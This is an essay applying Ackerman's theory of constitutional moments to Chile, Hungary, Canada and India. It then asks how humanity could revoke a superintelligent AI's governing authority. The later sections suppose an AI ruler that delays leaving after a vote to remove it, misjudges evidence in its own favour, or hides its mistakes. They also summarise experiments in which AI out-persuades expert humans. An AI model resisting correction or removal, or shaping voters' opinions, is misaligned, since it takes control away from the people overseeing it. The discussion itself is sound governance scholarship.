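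The moderate left in the convention needed the radical left to reach two-thirds, so it was reluctant to bargain with the right. Fernando Atria, one of the moderate left's leaders, admitted afterward that this strategy had worked in the convention but failed with the voters. The final text had 388 articles and defined Chile as a "plurinational" state that recognized its Indigenous peoples as nations. It also gave rights to nature and included a right to abortion. Pollsters found the "reject" side ahead by April 2022. In September every region voted against the draft, and only 8 of 346 municipalities voted for it, according to *Chile's Constitutional Reform Process Rebooted* (Nolte 2022).

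The parties tried again under tighter rules. Congress appointed twenty-four experts, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, who unanimously endorsed the draft they wrote. An elected council then had the power to change it. Voters chose that council in May 2023. In the month before the vote, criminals killed three police officers in three weeks, and the campaign was mostly about crime and immigration. Kast's Republican Party, which had opposed writing a new constitution at all, won 35 percent of the vote. Together with the traditional right, it could pass any clause. Voters rejected the resulting draft too, which a researcher quoted in DW's *Why Chileans rejected new constitution proposals* described as further to the right than Pinochet's constitution as later governments had amended it.

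### Why the first draft lost

The table suggests that a change in who voted explains much of the swing. Only about 40 percent of registered voters asked for a new constitution in 2020, and about 32 percent approved the draft in 2022. The "for" side lost at least a million votes, but the "against" side gained more than six million. The totals cannot show how individuals moved, though most of the new "against" voters had probably stayed home in 2020.

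In a 2022 analysis for the political science site Good Authority, Lautaro Cella and Eli Rau write that left-leaning Chileans reported voting in 2020 at a rate 17 points higher than right-leaning ones. They attribute this gap, which was unusual for Chile, to a united left and a divided right. Cella and Rau think compulsory voting widened the draft's defeat in 2022 but did not cause it, since the final polls already had "reject" about twelve points ahead. They estimate that the undecided voters, 13 percent of those polled, broke four to one against the draft, which would have widened the lead to about twenty points, most of the actual margin of twenty-four.

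Scholars disagree about why Chilean voters rejected the draft. Alemán and Navia, in *Chile's Failed Constitution*, blame a radical text, an amateurish convention and an unpopular president. The convention's reputation suffered when Rodrigo Rojas Vade, one of its best-known independents, who had campaigned as a cancer patient, admitted that he did not have the disease. Piscopo and Siavelis (2023), in *Chile's Constitutional Chaos*, put more weight on illiberal forces, and elsewhere they emphasize false stories about the draft, such as the claim that people would lose their homes. Verdugo and García-Huidobro doubt that misinformation can explain so large a margin.

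Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez, in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*, ran the most direct test of whether voters rejected the draft because of its content. During the campaign, they showed Chileans pairs of hypothetical constitutions and asked which one they preferred. Each constitution covered the nature of the state, the legislature, pensions, and the conflict between property and the environment. For each of these, the researchers randomly assigned the 1980 rule, the 2022 proposal, or an idea the convention had discarded.

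People who planned to vote "reject" mostly did not avoid constitutions that resembled the draft, which suggests that its contents were not the main reason they opposed it. They preferred a unitary state to a plurinational one but were indifferent about the rest, and respondents as a whole favored the draft's public pension system. Support for the government predicted the vote far better. A one-unit increase in that support went with a 56 percent increase in the chance of voting "approve," compared with 5 percent for a shift of one standard deviation to the left, though the units differ in size and the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Boric's approval fell from 50 to 37 percent between March and September, and support for the draft fell with it.

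The experiment covered four features of a very long text, so it cannot rule out that other clauses, such as the one on abortion, drove people away. Indifference is also a reason to vote no, since someone who sees little to gain from a new constitution may sensibly refuse the risk, especially when politicians promise another attempt. Still, the study makes it hard to describe the result as a considered judgment on the clauses. A better description is that most Chileans had never been attached to this project, and that undecided voters judged it by the people promoting it.

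### Did the process filter out a passing mood?

In one respect, Chile's design worked very well. Two successive elected assemblies reflected the public mood at the time, the first after the protests and the second after the police killings. Each wrote a constitution that suited its own side, and each time the electorate rejected it. If either assembly could have adopted its text without a referendum, Chile would now have a constitution that most voters opposed. Such rejections are rare, since about 96 percent of referendums on replacing a constitution end in approval, according to Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez.

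Chile's process rejected every proposal, so it is good evidence that a final vote prevents false positives, but not that the process would have recognized a settled judgment in favor of change if one had existed. After the first draft failed, 67 percent of respondents in a Cadem poll that Verdugo and García-Huidobro cite still agreed that Chile should have a new constitution. They need not have agreed on what it should say, because each could imagine the constitution he would have written. The 2020 vote had the same weakness because it came before there was any proposal, so Ackerman would have to treat it as a signal at most.

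The experts' draft also never went to a vote, although it was the only text that members of both the Communist and the Republican parties had signed. It might have passed or lost. Voters were offered only a left-wing draft and later a right-wing one as alternatives to the 1980 constitution, which survived by default.

Chileans also had little time to deliberate. They voted two months after receiving the convention's final text, whereas Ackerman's proposed referendum would require two votes four years apart. A longer interval might have kept Boric's approval rating from affecting the result, or at least averaged out his good and bad months.

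Other countries' referendums suggest further limits. French voters rejected a draft constitution in May 1946 and narrowly approved a second in October, when about a third of the electorate stayed home. That constitution lasted twelve years. In Iceland, about two-thirds of those who voted in 2012 wanted a new constitution based on a citizens' draft, but parliament let the plan lapse. Some Icelanders regard this as a betrayal of the popular will. They may be right, but only about half the electorate had voted, and Chile shows that a large majority at that level of turnout can prove little.

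Zúñiga (2022), in *El rechazo en el plebiscito chileno de 4 de septiembre de 2022*, argues that Chile's "constitutional moment" began in 2011, had strong and weak phases, and did not end when voters rejected the draft constitution. This reasonably describes a long political quarrel, but if a constitutional moment continues after defeat at the polls, the term no longer identifies a decision by anyone.

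### Hungary's two-thirds without a vote

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small Christian Democratic ally won 52.7 percent of the party-list vote in Hungary's April 2010 elections. Because the electoral system rewarded the largest party, they took 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, or 68 percent. A two-thirds vote of parliament could change any part of the constitution, so the alliance could amend it without votes from other parties. Orbán called the result a revolution at the ballot box and claimed a mandate for a new system of government.

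Fidesz had not campaigned on a new constitution. It introduced the text in March 2011 and passed it five weeks later, by 262 votes to 44. The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the proceedings. The government had mailed a questionnaire to Hungary's eight million voters, and fewer than a million replied. It held no referendum, and the new Fundamental Law took effect on January 1, 2012.

Hungary reversed the pattern of Ackerman's American cases, in which reformers broke the formal rules and pointed to the elections they had won as evidence that the people approved. Orbán's party followed the formal rules but had hardly any evidence that the people approved of its constitution, because voters had seen no proposal in 2010 and had no chance to reconsider before the text became law.

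The Constitutional Court resisted at first, striking down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay in October 2010. Parliament responded by removing most of the Court's power over budget and tax laws, and later enlarged the Court from eleven judges to fifteen. Roosevelt had failed to enlarge the Supreme Court because members of his own party turned against him. Orbán's party stayed united, so the Constitutional Court's retreat showed only that parliament was stronger.

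Fidesz won the next three elections, each time with two-thirds of the seats, and a defender of Orbán could argue that this meets Ackerman's requirement of repeated victories. But repeated victories are evidence of settled support only if the opposition has a fair chance to end them. In 2014, Fidesz kept its two-thirds even though its list vote fell to 45 percent. It had rewritten the election law, and international observers reported that it had an undue advantage in the campaign. Verdugo and García-Huidobro place the Hungarian constitution among those that served to entrench an authoritarian project.

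In 2021 the left held more than two-thirds of Chile's constitutional convention, about the same share as Fidesz held in Hungary's parliament, and many on the left were just as sure as Fidesz that they spoke for the people. The main difference was that Chile's rules required a referendum on the text.

### Canada and the rules that both sides must accept

Sujit Choudhry, in *Ackerman's Higher Lawmaking in Comparative Constitutional Perspective*, doubts that constitutional moments are great acts of popular deliberation. Ackerman's theory requires that the participants understood themselves to be following an alternative legal procedure, and the historical record does not show this. Even the Supreme Court opinions that are supposed to have accepted the informal amendments never mention such a procedure. Choudhry is left with a view of these moments as changes made outside the law because the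 amending rules have failed.

Choudhry argues that amending rules settle disputes only while both sides treat them as neutral. But any amending rule must specify whose consent counts, which implies a view of who belongs to the political community. When that is what the sides dispute, one of them sees the rule as its opponents' position in legal form. The Articles of Confederation gave every state a veto when the Federalists wanted a nation that could act without unanimity, and Article V required the consent of states when the Republicans wanted to put national citizenship first. A special procedure for changing the amending rule would only start the endless chain of procedures that Michelman described.

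His main example is Quebec. In 1981 the Canadian government and nine provinces agreed on rules for amending the constitution, but Quebec refused. Many Quebecers thought their province was entitled to a veto as the home of one of Canada's two founding peoples. When Quebec held a referendum on sovereignty in 1995, its government therefore planned to bypass the amending rules if it won. The sovereignty side lost by 50.6 percent to 49.4, with 94 percent of the electorate voting. The ballot asked whether Quebec should become sovereign after offering Canada a new economic and political partnership, so a voter could say yes and still hope to keep much of the existing relationship.

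The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether a province could secede on its own. The Court said in 1998 that it could not, but that if "a clear majority on a clear question" voted to leave, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. No such rule appears in the constitution, and according to Choudhry, the judges did not even refer to the part that contains the amending procedures. He concludes that they wrote a secession clause themselves because the legislators with the authority to do so could not have agreed on one.

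The Court's phrase resembles Ackerman's tests, since it concerns both how definite a proposal is and how broadly it is supported. But the judges left politicians to decide what "clear" meant, and the politicians disagreed at once. In 2000 the Canadian Parliament made the House of Commons the judge of whether a question and a majority were clear enough. Quebec's legislature replied with a law stating that half the votes plus one was sufficient.

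Choudhry explains well why people abandon formal procedures, but he does not address whether the public supports those who do. His account of the electorate raises a harder problem. The Court wrote of two legitimate majorities, one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole. If they disagree, no amount of deliberation or repeated voting will identify the will of the people, because the two sides are counting different people. In Chile, by contrast, the parties agreed about who could vote, and although thirty-four convention members declared that the 2019 agreement did not bind them, the convention kept to its main rules.

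### Leaders and succession

Choudhry also noticed that Ackerman wrote in "two voices." He scolded American lawyers for ignoring foreign constitutions, and then told them to look inward when they explained their own. Ackerman brought the two subjects together in *Revolutionary Constitutions* (2019), which covers India, South Africa, France, Italy, Poland, Burma, Israel and Iran. He no longer treats popular constitution-making as something peculiarly American, and he replaces the American stages with a sequence of four periods:

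1. A mass movement of outsiders challenges the old regime, and its members make real sacrifices for it.
2. The movement wins, and its leaders use their prestige to establish a new constitution.
3. The founders die or leave office. Their successors lack the same personal authority, and they compete with one another and with judges over who may speak for the revolution.
4. If the constitution survives this succession crisis, politicians and courts consolidate it, and it becomes the ordinary framework of politics.

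Ackerman also describes constitutions that began in other ways. In Britain, insiders made concessions in time to prevent a revolution, and in countries such as Spain, political elites negotiated a new order without a mass movement taking power. He thinks these paths give a constitution different sources of legitimacy and different weaknesses.

The first two periods roughly correspond to signaling and proposal, but no popular vote is required. India's constitution is Ackerman's leading example of success, and Indians never voted on it directly. Provincial legislators, whom a limited electorate had chosen in 1946, elected most of the assembly that wrote it. He attributes the constitution's authority to the Congress Party's long struggle against British rule and the standing of leaders such as Jawaharlal Nehru.

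The succession crisis is therefore the most informative stage, because observers cannot tell whether people support the constitution or its revered founder until the founder has left power. India's crisis came under Nehru's daughter, Indira Gandhi, who declared an emergency in 1975, jailed her opponents and amended the constitution to weaken the courts. Voters removed her in March 1977, and the next parliament reversed many of the changes.

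In Poland, the trade union Solidarity brought down communist rule in 1989, but its leader, Lech Wałęsa, missed the chance to use the movement's authority to create a new constitution. Politicians finally produced one in 1997, under a president who had been a communist minister. In the referendum, 53 percent voted for it, on a turnout of 43 percent. Ackerman connects this weak beginning to the ease with which a later government took over the constitutional court. That government lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so the text was evidently not enough to protect the institutions it described.

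A constitution's survival after its founders are gone is better evidence of lasting acceptance than a single landslide, but that evidence comes late. India's test came in 1977, twenty-seven years after its constitution took effect, when many voters were too young to remember 1950 or had not been born by then. Many were also furious about the government's forced sterilization campaign, so their vote against Indira Gandhi is as hard to interpret as the American vote for Roosevelt in 1936.

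## How would the stages apply to taking back a superintelligence's authority?

Indira Gandhi called the 1977 election herself and resigned when she lost it. Indian voters could remove her because she was one official among many and another party was ready to govern. A superintelligent AI that governed the world would have no human rival of equal ability, and it might run many of the systems that people would need in order to replace it. Most writers on superintelligence and public consent have considered the earlier question of whether anyone should build such an AI.

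### Consent to build, and power to withdraw

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The signers include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. In a poll of American adults quoted in the comments on a forum post (plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*), 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

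The signers did not define how much buy-in would count as strong, or whose buy-in was needed. One of them, writing for RUSI, a British defense institute, restated the condition as "widespread public consent." Consent is a stronger demand because people have to give it, whereas they can be content with something nobody asked them about.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, found that informed consent in medicine doesn't transfer to projects that affect many people. If every person had a veto, nobody could carry out such a project, and any weaker rule leaves some people without the right to opt out. He asked instead for elections with AI risk at the center of the campaigns and a well-informed electorate, which is close to Ackerman's third stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,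 compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Häggström replied in *Full speed ahead!*, where he put the requirement as consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He complained that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, which is an odd omission in a comparison with surgery, since surgeons ask for consent before they operate.

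Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, comes closest to the question of withdrawal. Rost imagines a "bounded superintelligent authority" with a limited mandate, such as monitoring treaties. Lower levels of government keep every power they have not delegated. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the authority, and they must reauthorize it periodically. Rost then judges the arrangement on six dimensions, each of which it would have to satisfy:

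| Dimension | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and penalize it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Do the governed control its power to interfere with them? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
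| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost argues that these checks weaken together when applied to a superintelligence, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate a system that understands the subject far better than they do. A central bank, by contrast, may explain itself badly and still answer to legislators who can replace its governor. A formal power to override a superintelligence is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Rost does not discuss how the public would decide to use that power, or how anyone would know that the public had decided.

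One older proposal for a human check on a ruling AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He suggested building an AI that acts on "coherent extrapolated volition," which Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines roughly as what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew and could think as fast. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) includes a right of withdrawal, under which the system would replace itself or shut down in an orderly way if people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be against this form of rule. People's present wishes would count for something, but predictable later regret could outweigh them. As Yudkowsky puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

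Yudkowsky and Ackerman both look for people's settled judgment rather than a passing mood. Ackerman's test has people argue for years and then looks at how they vote, while Yudkowsky's AI would predict where the argument would end. The prediction would be quicker and might be more accurate, but a ruling AI could reject a demand backed by 70 percent of humanity because it predicted that people would come to regret it, and nobody with lesser abilities could check that prediction.

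Yudkowsky also considered a human safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome before the system started and answer only yes or no. He worried about letting the past veto the future, since Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much that Americans of 2000 valued. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed a similar check on what he called a sovereign. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the book, defines this as an AI that acts autonomously in the world, possibly toward long-range objectives. A separate AI that only answered questions could describe in advance what the sovereign would do. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make the project's sponsors less willing to defer to the result. *Superintelligence 25*, from the same series, sensibly replies that nobody should give up an effective check against catastrophe to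 keep sponsors happy. It doubts that the check would work, however, because an AI that had misunderstood people's values might not know which parts of the future to show them.

These checks happen before the system takes power, or the system performs them on itself. Revocation would come later, from people who had lived under its rule for years. Albert and Frazier treat constitution-making as a series of steps that need varying degrees of popular participation, but they ask whether AI should help with those steps. Nobody seems to have applied Ackerman's stages to withdrawing authority from an AI, so this section extrapolates from his theory.

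This section assumes that humanity adopted a charter after long argument, gave a superintelligence authority over some or all of government, and reserved the right to take that authority back. It also assumes, as Rost does, that the superintelligence at least tries to fulfill its mandate, because no voting procedure will help if it doesn't.

### A signal from the whole world

A worldwide movement would need support in many countries as well as a large total. The European Union already has a rule that requires both. Its citizens can make the European Commission consider a proposal by collecting a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven member countries. A million is about one EU resident in 450, and the same proportion of the world's population would be roughly 18 million people. By Rost's count, the superintelligence statement had more than 133,000 signatories, or about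 one person in 60,000. The names show that concern crosses political lines, but Ackerman would not call the statement a signal from a people.

Governments could also send the signal. National parliaments holding a third of the votes allotted to them can force the Commission to review a draft law that they think belongs at a lower level. They first did so in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to strike. Rost reports that legal scholars complained the parliaments mostly disliked the policy and used the procedure because it was available. Governments would be at least as tempted to use revocation this way, since they would expect to inherit the power. A signal should therefore require both signatures and the support of parliaments, and it should only open the question of revocation.

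The depth of public support is harder to establish. Ackerman looks for sacrifice, but if the ruler had made life easy and leisure plentiful, spending an evening at a meeting would be almost no sacrifice. Better evidence would come from communities that chose to run their own courts, clinics or water systems without the ruler's help and accepted worse results for a while. They would also be practicing the skills that revocation requires. But poor towns may be less able than rich ones to cope with a worse clinic, so requiring this evidence from everyone would give the rich more say.

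### What the proposal must settle

"Take back control" is a slogan in Ackerman's sense, because people with incompatible aims can all support it. Rost's list of what human institutions may do with the authority already contains four different proposals. People might constrain the ruler by removing its control of the police, suspend it for a year, replace it with another system, or dissolve it. A definite text would have to give at least:

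- the powers that people are taking back, and those the ruler keeps;
- who receives each power, whether national governments, a world assembly or some less capable AI;
- the timetable, and who runs hospitals and power grids during the handover;
- what happens to the system itself, which could remain as an adviser, be stored intact or be destroyed.

Britain's departure from the European Union shows that voters can reject an existing arrangement without a majority forming for any replacement. In 2016, 52 percent of those voting chose to leave, on a ballot that did not specify what would replace membership. In early 2019 Parliament rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times, and none of the alternatives its members voted on won a majority. A revocation ballot that gave each voter only the Last Judge's single bit would risk the same result, with nobody governing in the meantime.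 The named successor should also face its leading rivals one at a time, as the pairwise test requires.

Some of the ruler's powers would probably not come from the charter. Rost describes three ways a capable authority grows. Legislatures see that it performs well and give it more policy areas, it exceeds its mandate in a crisis and people approve afterward, and the boundaries between policy areas are vague to begin with. Voters may never have debated most of the powers they would be taking back.

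### Who would speak for the ruler

Ackerman's third stage requires opponents who can organize and win. A superintelligence that had governed well would have many human defenders, such as patients who depended on its medicine and people in small countries who feared their neighbors. Politicians and generals with an obvious interest in getting their old powers back would oppose it, and neither side would need much encouragement to campaign.

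Whether the ruler should campaign is a harder question. In 1936 the justices gave their reasons in written opinions and left the campaigning to Hoover, Landon and Hearst. The ruler could likewise publish its reasons for opposing a proposal and answer factual questions from both sides. It shouldn't stay completely silent, because voters would need to know if, for example, it expected the power grid to fail within a year of its departure. But they would have trouble checking such a warning, because the ruler may understand the measures of its own performance better than anyone overseeing it.

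One partial remedy is to let several regions govern themselves for a few years before the final vote. Voters could then compare hospitals, crime and prices in those regions with conditions elsewhere, instead of relying only on the word of the ruler or its enemies. Much would depend on which regions volunteered, since a wealthy, well-run country would make self-government look easier than it would be for most of the world. But even an unrepresentative trial would give voters more to go on than the British had before the 2016 Brexit referendum.

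### Counting people and counting countries

If ratification counts people, the ten most populous countries could in principle outvote everyone else, since they have about 57 percent of the world's population. Counting countries is worse, because the 97 least populous members of the United Nations are a majority of its 193 members but have less than 4 percent of the world's people.

Federations often require a majority of both voters and states. An amendment to the Australian constitution needs a majority of voters nationally and in at least four of the six states. In 1977, 62 percent of Australians voted to hold elections for both houses of parliament together, and the proposal failed because only three states agreed. Australians could live with separate elections, but such a rule would be much harder to defend if 62 percent of humanity voted to end a superintelligence's authority and it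 stayed in power because too many of those voters lived in the same countries.

A claim about what humanity wants is most naturally tested by counting people rather than countries. The best argument for counting countries is that revocation would return power to them. A small country that had lived safely under the superintelligence might face a hostile neighbor the day after, and its people could reasonably want more protection than their share of a world vote. But the proposal's terms could protect them, for example with a defense guarantee or a longer transition, without giving them a veto over everyone else. Requiring substantial support on every continent, set well below a majority, would show whether the demand came from a few large countries.

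Letting countries leave one at a time, as Quebec's sovereignty movement hoped to leave Canada, would avoid some of these disputes when the authority is over schools or courts. It would not work for control of nuclear weapons or epidemics, because a country that left would still be next to the ruler's territory and share its air.

Any count also needs a list of voters. Yudkowsky proposed starting with the people now alive and letting them decide whether to admit anyone else, including chimpanzees. That is a reasonable starting rule for revocation too, and it would exclude copies of the ruler, which could otherwise multiply until they were a majority. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* accepts that a global deliberation run through AI models might reach an unrepresentative part of humanity, but answers that respected constitutional traditions began with exclusions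 at least as serious. The vote of 1788 did have such exclusions, but they are a reason to trust it less. If a government stopped its citizens from voting freely, officials could use the worst-case test from Reconstruction, counting every missing voter as a vote to keep the ruler and checking whether revocation still passed.

### The ruler in the Court's place

In Ackerman's account of the 1930s, the Supreme Court defended what an earlier public had decided, explained its reasons openly, forced the reformers to go back to the voters, and gave way when they kept winning. A superintelligent ruler could do the same. After a first vote to revoke its authority, it would decline to leave immediately and publish its reasons, perhaps that the vote came a month after a disaster, or that the proposal didn't say who would take over the courts. It would leave once the movement had answered these objections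 and won again.

The French tried something similar with a king. Under the constitution of 1791, Louis XVI could block a law only until two later legislatures had passed it in the same terms. He soon blocked measures against priests who refused an oath to the state and against nobles who had fled abroad. Crowds broke into his palace in June 1792, and the monarchy fell in August, before a new legislature had been elected. A rule of repeated votes works only while people believe that the delay will end and won't do too much harm in the meantime.

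The ruler would also differ from the Court in important ways. The justices were defending a constitution, while the ruler would be defending its own position. Judges depend on other officials to carry out their rulings, but the ruler might command those officials. The justices also grew old and Roosevelt replaced most of them, so the voters would have prevailed eventually even if Justice Roberts had never changed his vote. Rost points out that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the official isn't a person. The charter would therefore have to specify in advance how many votes the ruler could resist and for how long.

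A fixed limit means the ruler's surrender is no longer evidence of popular will. Ackerman treats the Court's surrender as evidence because the Court had a choice. If the charter compels the ruler to yield after the second vote, its surrender shows only that it obeys the charter. That is worth knowing, but all the evidence of what voters want must then come from the votes and the argument between them. If the ruler may decide for itself when the people have spoken, its surrender would mean more, but it might never surrender. The fixed limit is clearly the better choice for a ruler that nobody can outlive.

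### A panic and a settled demand

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40 percent of adults always want to revoke the superintelligence's authority. Then a fault in a system the superintelligence manages kills thousands of people, and support for revocation rises by 25 points. The extra support halves every year as the shock fades, so support after *t* years is 40 + 25 × (½)*ᵗ* percent. In a second world there is no accident, but years of argument have brought support to 53 percent, where it stays. In both worlds the charter requires a simple majority in two votes, one a year after the demand begins and the other four years later.

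| Time since the demand began | Panic | Settled demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (petition) | 61% | 53% |
| 1 year (first vote) | 52.5% | 53% |
| 2 years (poll) | 46% | 53% |
| 5 years (second vote) | 41% | 53% |

At the signaling stage, the panic looks like the stronger movement. The proposal stage may expose it if frightened people cannot agree on a successor, but a well-organized party with a text already written could still pass that stage. At the first vote the two movements are indistinguishable, and a single referendum would have ended the ruler's authority in both worlds. The years of mobilized deliberation separate them, so the second vote has different results in the two worlds.

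A panic could still win both votes if another accident of the same size happened in the roughly 17 months before the second. If such accidents occur at random, once a decade on average, the chance of one in that window is about 13 percent. A third vote four years later would cut the chance of panic winning every vote to around 2 percent, but it would also make it harder for a settled majority to win. If chance events on polling day typically move the result by three points either way (one standard deviation), a movement with 53 percent support wins any given vote 84 percent of the time, two in a row 71 percent of the time, and three in a row only 60 percent. Larger margins largely remove this problem, but Ackerman's own historical majorities were often narrow.

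Panic and considered judgment could also look alike in ways that no voting schedule would detect. A false belief can last for five years, especially once people have joined parties built around it, and the second vote would then reflect habit rather than considered judgment. A panic can also begin with a real discovery. If the accident revealed that the superintelligence had been hiding its mistakes, support for removing it might jump overnight and stay high because people had learned something true. The second vote would give the right result in this case, but four years late.

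That delay could be disastrous if the frightened people were right about the danger. The charter would need a faster and weaker remedy, and Rost's distinction between suspending an authority and dissolving it suggests one. A single majority vote could suspend the ruler's most dangerous powers for some months while the longer argument continued. People might die if a health system suddenly lost its manager, so the suspension should probably cover weapons and policing before hospitals.

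### How high should the bar be?

The argument for a high bar is that revocation would be a constitutional change. A dualist would say that the people who adopted the charter spoke through higher lawmaking, after years of argument, and that an ordinary majority has no more right to undo it than Congress does to repeal the First Amendment. People would also have built their lives around the superintelligence's rule, and a small shift in the polls should not upend them. A mistaken revocation might be permanent, because governments freed from the superintelligence could go to war, or one of them could build a more dangerous superintelligence while the others argued about what should replace the first.

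But revocation can also be seen as using a right already in the charter. A client can dismiss a lawyer without proving that the decision will survive four more years of reflection. Under the European Union's treaty, any member state may decide to withdraw in line with its own constitutional requirements, and Britain did not have to persuade the EU that its voters meant it. Ackerman needed his stages to judge changes made outside the amending clause, whereas people who invoke a revocation clause are following the written procedure. If the charter lets a simple majority revoke the superintelligence's authority, adding stages later would amend the charter in the superintelligence's favor.

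Philip Pettit, the republican philosopher Rost relies on, holds that people are unfree under any power that can interfere with them at will, even if it never does. On this view, a kind ruler that people can remove only after winning repeatedly for five years is closer to a master than one they can dismiss next month. The stages would also put the burden on the ruler's opponents, as they do on any reformers. Amar would let a simple majority of voters change a constitution, so he would hardly require more of people using a power they had kept.

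Rost includes periodic reauthorization in the definition of a bounded authority. The ruler would have to win a vote every ten years, say, to keep its powers, instead of its opponents having to win one to remove them. This removes the entrenchment, but a passing mood could still decide the vote. In the invented example, an accident three months before the scheduled vote would lead 61 percent to vote against the ruler and end its authority, even though most people would have wanted it back within two years.

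The charter's wording settles part of the dispute. If it lets a majority take back the superintelligence's authority, the stages are at most a way for voters to examine how serious they are. If it requires humanity's settled judgment, someone has to find out whether a judgment is settled, and the stages are a reasonable way to do that. Either way, powers that the superintelligence gained later, through ordinary statutes or in emergencies, should be as easy to take back as they were to give.

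How hard it should be to revoke a superintelligence's authority depends on whether people could undo a mistake. If revocation meant destroying the system, humanity could lose something in a panic that it could never recover, and requiring two votes several years apart would be a modest precaution. If the charter instead kept the system intact but without authority for ten years, a public that regretted its decision could vote to restore it. A simple majority in one vote would then be enough, because wrongly removing the system would mean a few bad years, while wrongly keeping it could leave people under a government they had rejected for as long as it lasted.

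## Could the result be trusted when the ruler has a stake in it?

However many votes a charter requires, someone has to announce that the public has met the requirement. In the American cases, neither side was far more capable than the voters, and journalists, judges and later historians could check each side's claims. A superintelligent ruler might understand the voters better than they understand themselves, and it would lose its authority if they met the requirement. The ruler imagined here tries to fulfill its mandate, so it would probably not fake a vote. But it could honestly misread evidence it had helped to shape, in its own favor, and possibly nobody else would notice.

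### Choosing the certifier

The ruler would be the best-informed certifier. It could follow every public argument, interview anyone willing to talk, and perhaps tell panic from conviction sooner than any schedule of votes would allow. But people could not check its verdict because, as Rost notes, a far more capable agent would understand its overseers much better than they understood it. The ruler might also dismiss a well-founded demand as a mood because it thought people's reasons were weak. Or, if its builders had made it very anxious not to dominate anyone, it might resign a week after a disaster, while most people were still frightened.

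A human court would not be judging its own case, and it can give reasons that other people can follow. But judges depend on the records they see. In 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election partly because the electoral commission did not obey the court's order to open its computer servers for inspection. The judges held the refusal against the commission without needing to know what was on the servers. A court certifying a revocation could do the same to a ruler that withheld records, but only if the judges knew the records existed.

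Judges also have loyalties. In 1877 Congress gave the disputed presidential election to a commission of ten legislators and five Supreme Court justices. Its eight Republicans outvoted its seven Democrats and awarded the disputed states to the Republican, Hayes.

A vote threshold set in advance leaves the certifier much less to interpret, but it can still go wrong. In 1979, 51.6 percent of those voting in Scotland supported an elected Scottish assembly. British law also required yes votes from 40 percent of everyone on the electoral register, and only 33 percent voted yes. Critics complained that the register still listed people who had died or moved away. If the ruler kept the register, a mistake in it could change the result without anyone tampering with a ballot. A proposal driven by panic would also meet the threshold if the panic lasted long enough.

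The counting should be simple. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines used in the 2005 election because ordinary citizens could not check the essential steps without expert knowledge. People can count paper ballots by hand.

Several independent bodies could correct one another's mistakes. Suppose that five of them, perhaps courts on different continents and a randomly chosen panel of citizens, each reach the wrong answer one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of the five will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Now add a 5 percent chance that something misleads all five at once, such as statistics from the ruler that they all use. The majority will then be wrong almost 6 percent of the time, and adding more bodies will hardly help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity's resilience has historically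 come from having many parts that do not fail for the same reasons.

| Certifier | Why it might wrongly find a demand unsettled | Why it might wrongly find a demand settled |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler | It discounts reasons it considers weak | It is too eager to avoid dominating people |
| A human court | It relies on the ruler's records, or favors the ruler | Its judges sympathize with the movement |
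| A fixed vote count | The threshold is too high, or the register is wrong | A panic outlasts the schedule |
| Several independent bodies | One captured body can block a verdict that needs them all | The same bad information misleads most of them |

The most defensible arrangement would combine a vote threshold set years earlier with rulings by independent bodies. People would count the votes, and the independent bodies would rule only on narrow questions of fact, such as whether the register was accurate and whether both sides could campaign. The ruler could give evidence but would have no vote on the verdict.

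### What the experiments on AI persuasion measured

An accurate count would still mislead if one side had shaped the opinions behind the votes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a project of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, is the largest direct comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

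| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the share they gave by 21 points, compared with 7 for professional canvassers.

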